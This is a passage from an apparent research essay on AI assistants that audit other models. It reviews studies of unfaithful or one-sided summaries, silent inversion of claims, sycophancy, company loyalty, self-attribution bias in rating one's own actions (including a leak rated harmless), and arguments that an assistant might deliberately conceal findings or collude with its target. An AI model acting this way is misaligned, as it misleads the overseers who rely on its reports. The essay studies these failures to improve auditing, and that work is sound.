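In the main test, recovery passed Yoo's threshold of about 0.09 in only two places, both at the last token of the questions about duties. It was 0.20 at layer 7 and 0.14 at layer 8. Nothing passed for the questions about authority. The result held when Yoo changed the order of the answers but disappeared with a differently worded prompt. Yoo interprets it as a signal involved in choosing an answer, too sensitive to wording to count as a stable mechanism for interpreting policy. The experiment did not test the features that the reports cited, so it doesn't prove their labels wrong, but the reports' many citations of policy concepts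 had no matching causal evidence.

### Adding internal evidence to surface evidence

The hybrid package gave the most favourable result. Its reports were more useful than those from surface evidence alone for 17 passages, less useful for 3 and equally useful for 40, while correctness and grounding hardly changed. The Chinese passage contained a right to complain as well as the duty of confidentiality. The report from the internal package covered only confidentiality, while the hybrid report covered both. The surface report also covered both, but its grounding was slightly less complete, so the hybrid package's gain over it was small even in this example.

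Misuse rose for all 60 passages. The hybrid package also averaged about 23 entries, against 3 in the surface package, so the extra usefulness might have come from having more material of any kind. Across the scored reports, however, larger packages tended to have more misuse (a rank correlation of 0.455) but not more usefulness (−0.029). Yoo suggests trying a hybrid package with shuffled internal evidence, to see whether the surface sentences protect the assistant from it. If usefulness stayed at 4.92 in that test, the content of the internal evidence could not have caused the gain.

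### When the internals are the only source of truth

Yoo's assistant could write a good report without any internal evidence, because everything it needed was in the passage. The internals of Gemma 2 2B could show at most how a small model had read the same text. It was therefore sensible for the assistant to rely on the passage, but it should not have cited internal evidence it had not relied on. An audit for a concealed goal is different, because the transcripts may contain no sign of the goal. In that case, an assistant that does not rely on the internals has little to go on except its general expectations of how models misbehave. A stronger assistant than Qwen 2.5 7B might also be better at noticing irrelevant evidence.

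There is some evidence that assistants do use internal evidence when the task is about the internals. Haklay and colleagues had an agent explain the parts of a circuit in GPT-2, and replaced each experimental result with a mixture:

(1 − α) × original result + α × scrambled result

The agent's accuracy fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7, even though the underlying model could recall the published answer, so the agent must have been using the experiments at least partly. At lower noise levels, accuracy barely changed, either because the agent fell back on memory or because it could still make out the pattern in the results.

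Using internal evidence helps only if the evidence contains the answer. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B, each with a hidden rule for making yes-or-no decisions from ten listed attributes, such as a car's colour and horsepower. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave a false explanation and some had no training in explaining it. An assistant saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with one interpretability tool's output for the same ten inputs, and predicted the model's decisions on new inputs.

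For models with no training in explanation, the assistant's predictions were right 75.0% of the time without a tool, 74.9% with labelled SAE features and 74.6% with the logit lens. RelP, a less readable method that estimates how much each attribute contributed to the decision, raised this to 79.7%. The pattern was similar for models that gave false explanations. In one set of models, Zhong and colleagues found that the attribute being scored explained 47% of the variation in logit-lens scores, while whether the rule used that attribute explained only another 2%. For RelP the figures were 3% and 56%. The logit lens mostly reflected what the input was about, so an assistant could have cited its output for every prediction without predicting any better.

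Zhong and colleagues also give a formal limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the decisions the assistant has seen, V the model's explanation of itself, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. If Acc* is the best accuracy that any predictor could achieve with the given information, then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the information that W provides about Y when D, V and X are already known. If I is zero, the tool can't raise the best achievable accuracy, however relevant its output looks. This can happen when a tool merely restates the input. An oracle that relies on text inversion does this, so an assistant that cites both the transcript and the oracle may be citing the same text twice. The experiments used simple planted rules in a small model, and the SAEs came from the model before it learned them, so SAEs could be more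 informative about a behaviour that developed in ordinary training.

Results from shuffled evidence also need to be interpreted differently when there is no passage. Yoo's assistant could have compared the entries with the passage and noticed that they didn't match. An assistant that has only internal evidence may be unable to tell that it came from another model. If it then reports the other model's concealed goal, it has used its evidence properly, and whoever supplied the records made the mistake. It is more worrying if the report's conclusion stays the same after the shuffle, because that suggests the assistant didn't rely on the evidence.

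Auditors would also find such a report harder to detect. Yoo's reviewers could recognise a correct conclusion with bad evidence because they could check the evidence against the passage. Suppose instead that an assistant concludes that every target is sycophantic, because sycophancy is common, and always finds a feature about praise to cite. Its reports will be correct for sycophantic models but wrong for a model with a rare concealed goal, and the citations will look equally good in both cases.

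## Summaries that lean in one direction

An assistant that always finds sycophancy makes the same error in every audit. Suppose a record contains ten findings, five reassuring and five worrying. Assistant A reports three of each. Assistant B reports all five reassuring findings and one worrying one. Both have coverage of 6/10, but B's auditor gets a far more favourable picture of the target. Subtracting one reporting rate from the other shows the difference:

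lean = share of reassuring findings reported − share of worrying findings reported

The lean is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for A and 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 for B. Errors that consistently favour one side are characteristic of motivated summarisation. Repeating an audit averages out random errors but not a lean. The lean can also be negative, as when an assistant exaggerates every sign of danger for an auditor who is looking for danger.

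A summary can lean in one direction because of norms the assistant learned in training, such as a habit of correcting claims that seem false or harmful. It can also lean because of a tendency to please the reader or the organisation that commissioned the audit, or the assistant may be deliberately concealing something. Only deliberate concealment requires the assistant to have a goal that an honest report would hinder.

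If an assistant reports worrying findings less often than reassuring ones, that doesn't prove its summaries are biased, because the worrying findings may be harder to understand. A fair test compares findings that differ only in whether they are worrying or reassuring.

### Documents that contradict what a model believes

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, ran a test of this kind with 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair used the same template, which presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. One claim agreed with what models believe (for example, that mRNA vaccines do not alter DNA), and the other conflicted with it (for example, that COVID-19 vaccines permanently alter DNA).

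The researchers asked 22 models to summarise each document in one sentence. Some of these were checkpoints, versions of the same model saved at different stages of training. A judge model counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer. In a check on 100 summaries, the majority of five human raters agreed with the judge every time on whether a summary was faithful. The main measure was

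FaithGap = faithfulness rate on agreeing documents − faithfulness rate on conflicting documents

All 22 models had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The table shows eight of them. "Imitation only" marks checkpoints trained on example answers but not yet on people's preferences between answers.

| Model | Faithful, agreeing | Faithful, conflicting | FaithGap | FaithGap when reasoning first |
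|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B, imitation only, no safety data | 94.5% | 90.7% | 3.8 | 12.5 |
| Tulu-3 70B, imitation only | 97.1% | 92.9% | 4.2 | 15.3 |
| Tulu-3 70B, after preference training | 96.7% | 65.5% | 31.2 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 97.1% | 89.9% | 7.2 | 12.4 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 95.7% | 69.6% | 26.1 | 40.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0% | 83.2% | 15.8 | 24.7 |
| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 78.6% | 20.5 | 21.1 |
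| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 66.7% | 32.3 | 32.1 |

The models were nearly perfect on the agreeing documents, so the task was not too hard. The average gap was 30.7 points on documents about health and science misinformation or social stereotypes, and 16.8 points on false facts and mathematics. The gap was about zero on contested questions, such as whether the multiverse is a scientific hypothesis. It therefore seems to depend on whether the document contradicts something the model confidently believes.

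### Scale and preference training

Within a model family, the gap tended to grow with size. The results only partly support Zahraei and colleagues' conclusion that better models are less faithful reporters. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o had smaller gaps than Llama 70B, and among the Tulu-3 checkpoints trained only to imitate standard example answers, the larger model had the smaller gap (4.2 points, against 6.3).

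Preference training had a more consistent effect. These models were trained with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO raised the gap from 6.3 to 26.1 points for the smaller Tulu-3 model and from 4.2 to 31.2 for the larger one, and roughly doubled it in both sizes of another open model, OLMo-3. A final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers never reduced the gap by more than 3.7 points.

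The researchers propose that models learn from preference data to reject faithful summaries of harmful claims. To test this, they trained their own models with and without safety data. Leaving out the safety data reduced the gap after DPO from 40.4 to 32.9 points on the misinformation and stereotype documents, but increased it from 20.8 to 25.0 on false facts and mathematics, so safety data is only a partial cause. In another experiment, they reran DPO on pairs in which the faithful summary was the preferred answer, which reduced the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They did not measure whether the retrained model had become less safe or less capable.

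### Silent and visible failures

DPO also made the failures harder to see. The worst kind is *silent inversion*, in which the summary states the opposite of the document without any sign of the change, leaving readers with a false belief about what the document claimed. On the misinformation and stereotype documents, the larger Tulu-3 model was faithful 90.9% of the time before DPO and inverted 6.2% of the claims. After DPO, it was faithful 36.3% of the time and inverted 46.9%. Hedging, such as writing "claims" where the document had "confirmed", still lets readers learn what the document claimed, and it rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

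Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost the same overall gap as this Tulu-3 model but failed differently. It refused to summarise 46.6% of the misinformation and stereotype documents and silently inverted only 1.3%. When a document contained false facts or mathematics, it often summarised the claim and then added a correction. An auditor would notice a refusal or a correction, so the model with the largest FaithGap is not the most dangerous to rely on. Gemma-3 27B attached a separate disclaimer to 24.4% of its summaries of the misinformation and stereotype documents, which is probably best for a reader because it preserves both the claim and the model's disagreement.

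Telling a model to report only what is in the document can make its summaries more faithful. With this instruction, GPT-4o's faithfulness on conflicting documents rose from 78.6% to 96.1%, but Gemma-3 12B's fell from 86.7% to 80.1% because the instruction also ruled out the disclaimers that had kept many of its summaries faithful. An auditor who tells an assistant to leave out its own opinions may lose the only visible sign that the assistant disagrees with the evidence.

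Asking the models to reason before summarizing widened the gap for 17 of the 22. The gap narrowed for four Tulu-3 checkpoints that had been through preference training and, very slightly, for Claude. With reasoning, Claude became much less faithful to both kinds of document. It faithfully summarized only 10.3% of the conflicting documents and 42.4% of the agreeing ones, because it often recast them as fiction, satire or hypothetical scenarios.

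On real text, reasoning had the opposite effect. When seven models summarised 328 social media posts containing health misinformation, reasoning lowered the average rate of unfaithful summaries from 40.9% to 30.5%. Most failures were hedges, and only two of 4,592 responses were silent inversions, perhaps because the posts stated their claims less forcefully. The posts had no agreeing versions, so disagreement may not explain every failure. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to survey questions with people's answers and found that models leaned towards benevolent ones, but less so when they reasoned first. Auditors therefore can't assume that reasoning will reduce a lean or increase it.

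### From health claims to interpretability records

An assistant that expects AI systems to be honest might soften a record such as "the model represents deception here", but Zahraei and colleagues did not test interpretability evidence. The near-zero gap they found on contested questions suggests that the assistant would need a confident expectation about the target to do this. Assistants are unlikely to have such expectations about most records, since few models have firm beliefs about details such as which features are active at layer 20.

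There is some evidence that models are biased in favor of AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) found in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* that models' salary estimates rose by about 10% when only the job title changed, from a non-AI one to a closely matched AI one. But expecting AI jobs to pay well is very different from expecting AI systems to be honest. An assistant could instead lean towards alarm because it expects misalignment, or because it was trained to put safety first and treats reporting a sign of deception as the safe choice.

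If the effect does carry over, the assistant will probably hedge findings more often than reverse them, because feature labels and descriptions of activations rarely contain claims as forceful as those in the invented studies. Summaries can also tone down evidence without favouring either side. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that most of the older models tested changed the framing of product reviews and news interviews in about 15% of summaries. For the product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. An assistant with the same tendency might make an alarming record sound routine.

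### Pleasing the reader

Some forms of sycophancy are harder to spot in a summary than flattery or open agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) counts it as sycophancy to leave out a relevant concern because raising it would be uncomfortable, or to match the user's apparent certainty instead of the strength of the evidence. Suppose an auditor writes, "We're fairly confident this model is safe. Please summarise the feature data." A sycophantic assistant could omit the one concerning feature and express the same confidence, without saying anything false about the features it does mention.

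Training can reward an assistant for agreeing with the user. *PARROT* (2025) describes an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of about 15,000 comparisons between answers, in which matching the user's beliefs made an answer about 6% more likely to be preferred. Reward models can have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) took questions on which reward models preferred the right answer, then added a user's suggestion of a wrong one. The models switched to the user's answer in 11.7% to 86.9% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions.

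Evidence from summaries is weaker. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had two models summarise 200 Swiss court rulings for readers in different legal roles. They measured lean much as defined above, as the share of favourable facts included minus the share of unfavourable ones. In criminal cases, summaries for the defence leaned towards the defendant by 1.2 or 4.1 percentage points, depending on which model did the scoring. Summaries for prosecutors leaned the same way by 0.1 or 1.9 points. But summaries with no specified reader leaned towards the defendant by 4.7 or 4.8 points, at least as much as those for the defence. This measure therefore gives little sign that the models chose facts to suit the reader.

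The pattern was clearer to three legally trained annotators, who judged all of one model's defence summaries favourable to the defence, but fewer than 20% of its prosecution summaries. They reviewed only five criminal cases, and the defence prompt had asked for arguments that supported the client. The slant they noticed may have come from the model following that instruction, more through argument and emphasis than through its choice of facts. Cho and colleagues suggest that models could also infer a reader's role from earlier conversations and tailor their summaries without being asked, but they did not test this. If it happens, a company's safety team and a government regulator could receive different summaries of the same records.

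### Favouring the developer

An assistant may also favour the company that made it, which matters when that company also made the target. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. The models answered 25 kinds of prompt, such as requests to give context or say how a story reflected on the company, and judge models scored how favourable each answer was. The researchers estimated how much more favourably models treated stories about their own maker, adjusting for how generous each model was overall and how bad each story was. They preregistered their hypotheses and methods.

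On this scale, 0 is impartial, and 1 would mean entirely favourable answers about the model's own company and entirely unfavourable ones about every other company. The estimates were 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI. Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no detectable partiality. At all four companies whose models showed partiality, the newest models were the least partial. Finke and Casper suggest that models may be improving, that newer models may recognise the test more often, or that the pattern may be a coincidence.

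One task in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) is closer to summarization than answering questions about news stories is. A user asked for research papers on whether it matters that a job is interesting, with a two-sentence summary of each. The user was choosing between an interesting current job and a less interesting one with higher pay and a small team to lead. Only the names of the two companies varied, which should have had no bearing on the literature.

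All the Claude models described the research as more supportive of leaving when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user already worked there. One paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job into a meaningful one. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when Anthropic was making the offer and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper also differed, with some stressing the limits of reshaping a job and others stressing the freedom that a team leader has to do it. On a scale from 0 (stay) to 100 (leave), the average summary scored 60 when the offer came from Anthropic and 53 when the user would be leaving Anthropic. An audit report could lean in the same two ways, through the choice of records and the way they are described, even if every sentence passed a check against its source.

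OpenAI's models showed no bias in this task, and Google's were slightly biased against their own company. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, which may make Claude look worse by comparison. Most models mentioned a possible bias in fewer than 1% of their answers, but Claude Fable 5 mentioned a conflict of interest in 54.6% of its answers when Anthropic was making the offer.

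The effect also varies when models act as graders. Finke and Casper found no partiality in their judge models, though the judges weren't told which company's model wrote each answer. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that some older models favour their own answers, while others show no bias or a bias against them. A model's leniency towards its own actions raises further problems when it audits itself. When the assistant is separate from the model being audited, the evidence supports a modest worry about some developers' models, and none of that evidence comes from interpretability records.

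### The argument for deliberate concealment

A trained habit could explain all the leans described so far. The argument that an assistant might deliberately conceal findings depends on four premises: the assistant has a stake in what the auditor believes, recognises the situation, can distort the report unnoticed, and chooses to do so.

The assistant might have a stake because the target is a related model that it would prefer to see deployed, or because a bad audit would hurt its developer. Finke and Casper consider a version of this, in which a model comes to protect its company's reputation in order to preserve or promote itself. They also consider that developers may have intended the partiality, or caused it by accident, for instance by training on text written by their own employees. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, so favouring a company in conversation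 is poor evidence that a model has a goal of protecting it. An assistant from an unrelated developer may have no stake.

To recognise the situation, the assistant has to know that a record bears on this stake and that the report will influence a decision. This is easy when a feature is labelled "deception" in a file named after the target, but an auditor can make it harder by removing names. In another test, Betley and colleagues gave coding agents sets of answers that were all written by one model but labelled as coming from different models. The agents favoured some labels, and the bias disappeared when the researchers told them to load only the questions and answers. Removing names is less effective when the records themselves identify the model, for example by including its name or characteristic phrases.

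An assistant may find it easy to distort a single report unnoticed, since a missing finding leaves no trace. Finke and Casper argue that the partiality they measured is undetectable in ordinary use and shows up only in large statistical tests. But the assistant doesn't know which records someone else will read, and the log of its tool calls shows which ones it opened. Hiding the same kind of finding in audit after audit would also create a pattern that statistical tests can detect.

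The premise that the assistant chooses to conceal has the least direct support. Zahraei and colleagues classified the reasoning of three leading models on conflicting documents and found that each model decided to be faithful and then wrote an unfaithful summary in at most 0.4% of its cases. Claude usually argued in its reasoning that the document was misinformation, which is a poor reason to misreport it but is stated openly. GPT-4o more often changed the claim without mentioning the change in its reasoning, so reading the reasoning would not have revealed it.

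*Value Leakage* provides stronger evidence that a model's account of its own motives can be wrong. Models had to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, after the user had promised a donation to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. In one run, the good cause would benefit from an answer below 40 million, and Claude Opus 4.6 revised its estimate from 54 million to 36 million while calling it honest. Betley and colleagues conclude that a model behaving like this is either unaware of what it is doing or aware and dishonest. The experiment doesn't establish that the model was aware, so it doesn't show that the model was concealing its motives.

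Researchers trained models to hide things for AuditBench and the Haiku audit, which shows that models can conceal but not that an ordinary assistant would choose to. The argument needs all four premises to be true, so it is less certain than any one of them. The premises are not independent, though, because a more capable assistant is more likely both to recognise its situation and to distort a report skilfully. Copies of the same model would probably share any stake, so adding copies to an audit would offer little protection.

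A lean that comes from habit is easier to correct for than one that comes from concealment. If an assistant habitually softens worrying findings, an auditor can measure how often it does so and allow for that when reading its reports. An assistant that was deliberately concealing findings could report accurately whenever it suspected a check and omit findings only in the audits that mattered to it.

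## When the assistant is the model being audited

An assistant has its most direct stake in an audit when it is the target. Even if it doesn't try to conceal anything, the audit can go wrong because the assistant may overlook the same things as the target or judge the target's actions too kindly. How serious these risks are depends on how closely the two models are related.

The assistant is closest to the target when the target does something and then explains its own internals in the same conversation, as Kim and colleagues propose. A *fresh instance* runs on the target's weights but sees only what the auditor gives it. A *fine-tuned copy* started from the target's weights and then had further training, like the verbaliser in an NLA. A *sibling* is a separate model that the developer trained with much the same data and methods, such as the previous version of the target. Developers can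 also use a more distant model, as in the Haiku audit, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the much older Claude Haiku 3.5.

| Assistant | Shared blind spots | Leniency | Shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, same conversation | All | Large in some experiments | Yes, if the target has one |
| Fresh instance | All | Smaller, but familiar text may still score well | Yes, but it may not recognise itself |
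| Fine-tuned copy | Most | Little direct evidence | Only if the goal arose before the copying |
| Sibling | Many | Some evidence of favouring relatives | Only if the goal came from shared training |
| Distant model, same developer | Fewer | Possible loyalty to the company | Less likely |

The entries for blind spots and goals are mostly inferences from how developers make these models. A model that was never trained to treat flattery as a fault may flatter its users and also fail to report flattery when it appears in a record. A related model trained on the same preference data could easily have the same blind spot.

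Whether a model and its copy share a concealed goal depends on when the goal arose. If a developer trains only the copy further and it acquires the goal during that training, the original doesn't have the goal and could audit the copy without sharing its motive. If the goal arose before the copying, both models have it. Auditors looking for an unknown goal can't know which case they are in.

The main auditing experiments don't measure this risk. In AuditBench and the Haiku audit, researchers planted the hidden behaviour in the target but not in the assistant. Assistants often failed anyway, and one that shared the target's goal might do worse.

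### Judging an action in the same conversation

Leniency is easier to measure than a shared goal. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate an action's correctness or risk out of 10. In the baseline, the action appeared in the first user message of a new conversation. In the *previous-turn* format, it appeared as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the *same-turn* format, the model produced the action and rated it in one reply. A model shows self-attribution bias if it rates an action more favourably in either of the last two formats than in the baseline.

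One task was to write patches for real software bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix. The researchers ran each project's own tests to find out which patches worked, then calculated the chance that a working patch got a higher rating than a failing one. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, this chance was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format.

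The drop occurred because GPT-5 raised its ratings of failing patches more than its ratings of working ones. Claude Sonnet 4 also rated GPT-5's patches and scored 0.99 even when they appeared as Claude's own replies, so the format alone didn't cause the drop. These figures come from one task and are not an average over the ten models.

In another coding task, the researchers planted comments, supposedly from a project's maintainers, to trick models into writing insecure code. They kept only the patches where this worked. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the format implied that the model had written it.

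The largest rating changes came from computer-use tasks. In one simulation, a model handles company email under threat of replacement and can forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak at 9 or 10 for risk in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large shifts towards harsher ratings were five to ten times rarer than large shifts towards lenient ones. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room for hidden reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias on insecure code.

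Telling a model who wrote a patch had little effect on how it rated the patch. Khullar and colleagues showed models identical insecure patches in a new conversation. They either said that the model itself had written the patches, said that another model had, or didn't say who had. A given model's average ratings typically differed by less than half a point across these conditions. Risk ratings fell much further when a patch the model had actually written appeared as its own earlier turn in the conversation.

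The researchers suggest that producing an action commits the model to it. In a multiple-choice test, models tended to rate an option more favourably once they had chosen it, which fits this explanation. The mechanism is unknown.

The bias often shrank or disappeared when someone else had produced the action. Seven of ten models gave harsher average ratings to essays they had not written when the format implied that they had, and Gemma 3 27B was harsher by 2.42 points. The exception was a set of 200 computer-use scenarios, half of them about phishing or scams, where ratings shifted even though the researchers had supplied the actions. A developer who tests a model's self-monitoring on a fixed set of examples may therefore miss bias that appears when the model judges its own work.

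None of these experiments used interpretability evidence, but the same bias could arise in an audit that does. If an auditor shows the target its feature activations at the end of a transcript and asks what they reveal about its last action, the target is interpreting evidence about its own earlier turn, and the bias appeared when models judged their own earlier turns. Auditors may be tempted to use this setup because the software can reuse the computation it has already done on the conversation. The size of the effect in a real audit is uncertain, since Khullar and colleagues did not study long conversations and saw few extreme actions that arose naturally.

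They also point out that the result resembles collusion, in which scheming models cover for one another, although the models they tested were probably not scheming. If an auditor catches a target excusing its own behaviour, that is a reason to distrust the target's report, but only weak evidence of a hidden goal.

### What a fresh context leaves in place

Auditors can avoid most of this bias by copying the transcript into a new conversation. GPT-5 judged its own patches very well in that setting. But the new instance has the same weights, so it will misread a feature label in the same way if the error comes from what the model has learned.

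A fresh instance may still be too generous towards the target's transcripts. Khullar and colleagues cite work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models give higher scores to text they find predictable, and a model's own writing is predictable to it wherever it appears. There is less reason to expect this leniency with a table of patching results. According to Khullar and colleagues, *Play Favorites* also found that models can prefer the outputs of related models, so replacing the target with a sibling model might not solve the problem.

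A more capable assistant may not be fairer either. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study in which Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models. Greater capability did not reduce the models' preference for their own work and sometimes increased it.

A shared goal would also survive, but to protect itself, the fresh instance would first have to realise that the records describe a copy of itself. Researchers disagree about whether it could recognise the target's writing once the auditor has removed the names. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) cites two studies in which models recognised their own text more often than chance, and another in which ten models rarely did.

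### How well models can describe themselves

A model might make up for these weaknesses if it knew things about itself that an outsider could not. Blandfort and Pawar tested this by asking models to predict their own behaviour. They used nine public evaluations, on topics such as sycophancy, discrimination and lying under pressure, and divided each into conditions. In the sycophancy test, each condition was a school or university subject, and the model had to predict how often it would abandon a correct answer in that subject when a user objected.

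Six of their twelve entries were small or medium-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without reasoning. The score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 means predictions track behaviour perfectly and 0 means they don't track it at all.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, model asked about itself | 0.04 |
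| Same description, model asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Model's own past results, model asked about itself | 0.19 |
| Same past results, read by Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.28 |
| Exact test questions, model asked about itself | 0.24 |
| Exact test questions, model asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Exact test questions, other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, no model asked | 0.53 |

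With the exact questions, the small difference between asking a model about itself and asking about AI agents in general could be due to chance. A model's answers about itself also matched other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (0.25 compared with 0.27). The models were apparently describing how AI assistants tend to behave, which they could have learned from text about AI.

This might mean only that models behave alike. They did on the test of academic ability, where only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to a model. In two tests where agents had to follow a company's policies while serving customers, though, that share reached about 97%, and self-predictions beat generic ones, scoring 0.11 against −0.09 in one test and 0.22 against 0.02 in the other. But the average of other models' answers about themselves did about as well or better, scoring 0.24 and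 0.21, so this advantage doesn't demonstrate self-knowledge.

When asked about "you", models consistently gave lower estimates of harmful behaviour than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the difference was 15 percentage points, or 9 when models saw the exact questions. Caution about giving high numbers can't explain this, because models predicted higher scores for themselves on the test of ability. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned tests. Models also understated harmful behaviour in those planned tests.

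A difference between the tasks may explain why the flattering shift appears when a model predicts its own behaviour, while saying who wrote a patch hardly changes its rating. A model rating a patch can read the code, but a model predicting its own behaviour has little evidence and may fall back on a favourable picture of itself. Interpretability evidence is often ambiguous, so a self-audit might be closer to self-prediction than to rating a patch. The experiments described here did not test this directly, but the possibility is a reason to remove the target's name even when the assistant works in a fresh context.

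Larger models did not predict their own behaviour detectably better than smaller ones, although the uncertainty was too wide to rule out a modest improvement. Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the kind of behaviour they had trained on, but the training changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described their earlier behaviour.

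Other researchers have reached more favourable conclusions about introspection. Blandfort and Pawar cite Binder and colleagues, who trained models to predict properties of their own responses and concluded that the models had privileged access to themselves. They also cite a 2025 study in which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported that models have some awareness of their own activations and that this awareness increases with capability.

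The results can be reconciled. A property of a single response is represented in the computation that produces it, so training can teach a model to report it. How often a model gives in to users across hundreds of conversations depends on its weights as a whole, and no single activation represents it. On this account, a target might be able to report that it is currently thinking about a test, but not how often it behaves differently in tests. Auditors usually want to know about such tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar leave open whether a model's awareness of single activations could ever allow it to describe its broad tendencies.

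A model may also fail to report what is in an activation it has access to. In Bazzani and Mossing's work, for example, Qwen3-8B usually guessed facts about a writer more accurately when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations.

### The case for a self-audit

The strongest argument for using a copy of the target is that activations are hard to interpret outside the model that computes them. A direction that represents "rabbit" in one model may represent nothing in another. A copy starts with the same directions as the target, which is one reason to build an NLA's verbaliser from the target.

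It is unclear how much this head start matters. The copy doesn't have to be exact, since activation oracles and NLAs built for one model have revealed secret words in variants of it. To find out whether a copy does better than an outsider, researchers would need to train an unrelated but similarly capable model to describe the same activations, then compare the results.

Even if a copy of the target reads activations best, that isn't a reason for a copy to write the report. The assistant writing it normally works from feature labels, descriptions and patching results, which are text or numbers that another model can also read. The Haiku audit used a copy of the target only in the NLA. Auditors can therefore use a copy to read activations without letting it control which findings reach them.

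If the target has learned to conceal a goal, a copy of it used in the tool might also conceal that goal when describing activations. The Haiku audit gives some evidence against this, because the copy's descriptions sometimes revealed the target's hidden motive. Training a verbaliser to describe activations may weaken the habit of concealment, but one planted secret isn't enough evidence that it always will.

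A supporter of self-audit can also argue that the reward for good reconstruction discourages the verbaliser from leaving things out. This is true, but the penalty may be tiny. Suppose a concealed goal accounts for 1% of the squared length of an activation that has length 1. A description that omits the goal but allows everything else to be reconstructed perfectly leaves an error of 0.01. If guessing the average activation would give an error of 0.5, then

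FVE = 1 − 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.98

The Claude NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8, leaving 10 to 20 times as much variance unexplained as this goal would account for, so an NLA could omit the goal and still match their scores. Omitting a goal that strongly affects the activation would raise the loss more. But the loss depends on how much of the activation a finding explains, while an auditor cares about how dangerous the finding is.

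The reward also applies only to the description. If the verbaliser mentions the goal, its training does not encourage the assistant to read that sentence or include it in the report.

Developers have practical reasons to choose a related assistant. A developer's newest model may be both its most capable assistant and the model that needs auditing. The developer may also be unwilling to send records from an unreleased model to a competitor. These are reasonable grounds for accepting some risk, but they don't make the assistant's report more trustworthy.

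### Claude models in Anthropic's evaluations

Developers already use models to help evaluate those same models. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a public document about the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reports that it used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the model's evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. The instances that did this work were, in the terms used above, fresh instances of the target.

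Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could influence the systems meant to measure its capabilities. It believes the risk was not significant in this case because it considers models trained with its current methods unlikely to have dangerous, coherent, misaligned goals, and it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. But it warns that as models improve and schedules stay tight, staff may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It says it is monitoring the risk and developing mitigations.

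The second reason is partly circular if any of the evidence depended on tools that Opus 4.6 had repaired or results it had analysed, though Anthropic also consulted outside experts and used third-party assessments. Both reasons concern dangerous goals, but an honest model could still introduce an error into its own evaluation, or miss one, because of a blind spot.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford, who objected that Opus 4.6 and other Claude models had done so much of the evaluation. Mowshowitz shared the concern about time pressure, but thought he would probably have accepted the model's release if Anthropic had tested it properly.

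Anthropic tested whether Claude models rated transcripts higher when told that Claude had written them, according to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, while the effect for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 was under 0.2 points on a 10-point scale.

This is reassuring about labels, but it doesn't rule out a model being biased towards actions in its own earlier turns. Some of the models that Khullar and colleagues tested had a strong bias of this kind, even though labels had little effect on them. Two Claude models could also share blind spots and overlook the same problem, whatever the label on the transcript.

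Other Claude models did much of the work in the assessment of Claude Opus 4.8. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, summarised training transcripts to help screen them for worrying behaviour, and scored how well the new model followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual safety training took part in about 2,600 automated audit sessions. Anthropic acknowledged that scores from Opus 4.7 might reflect that model's biases. The UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, ran their own evaluations, but on a narrower range of scenarios.

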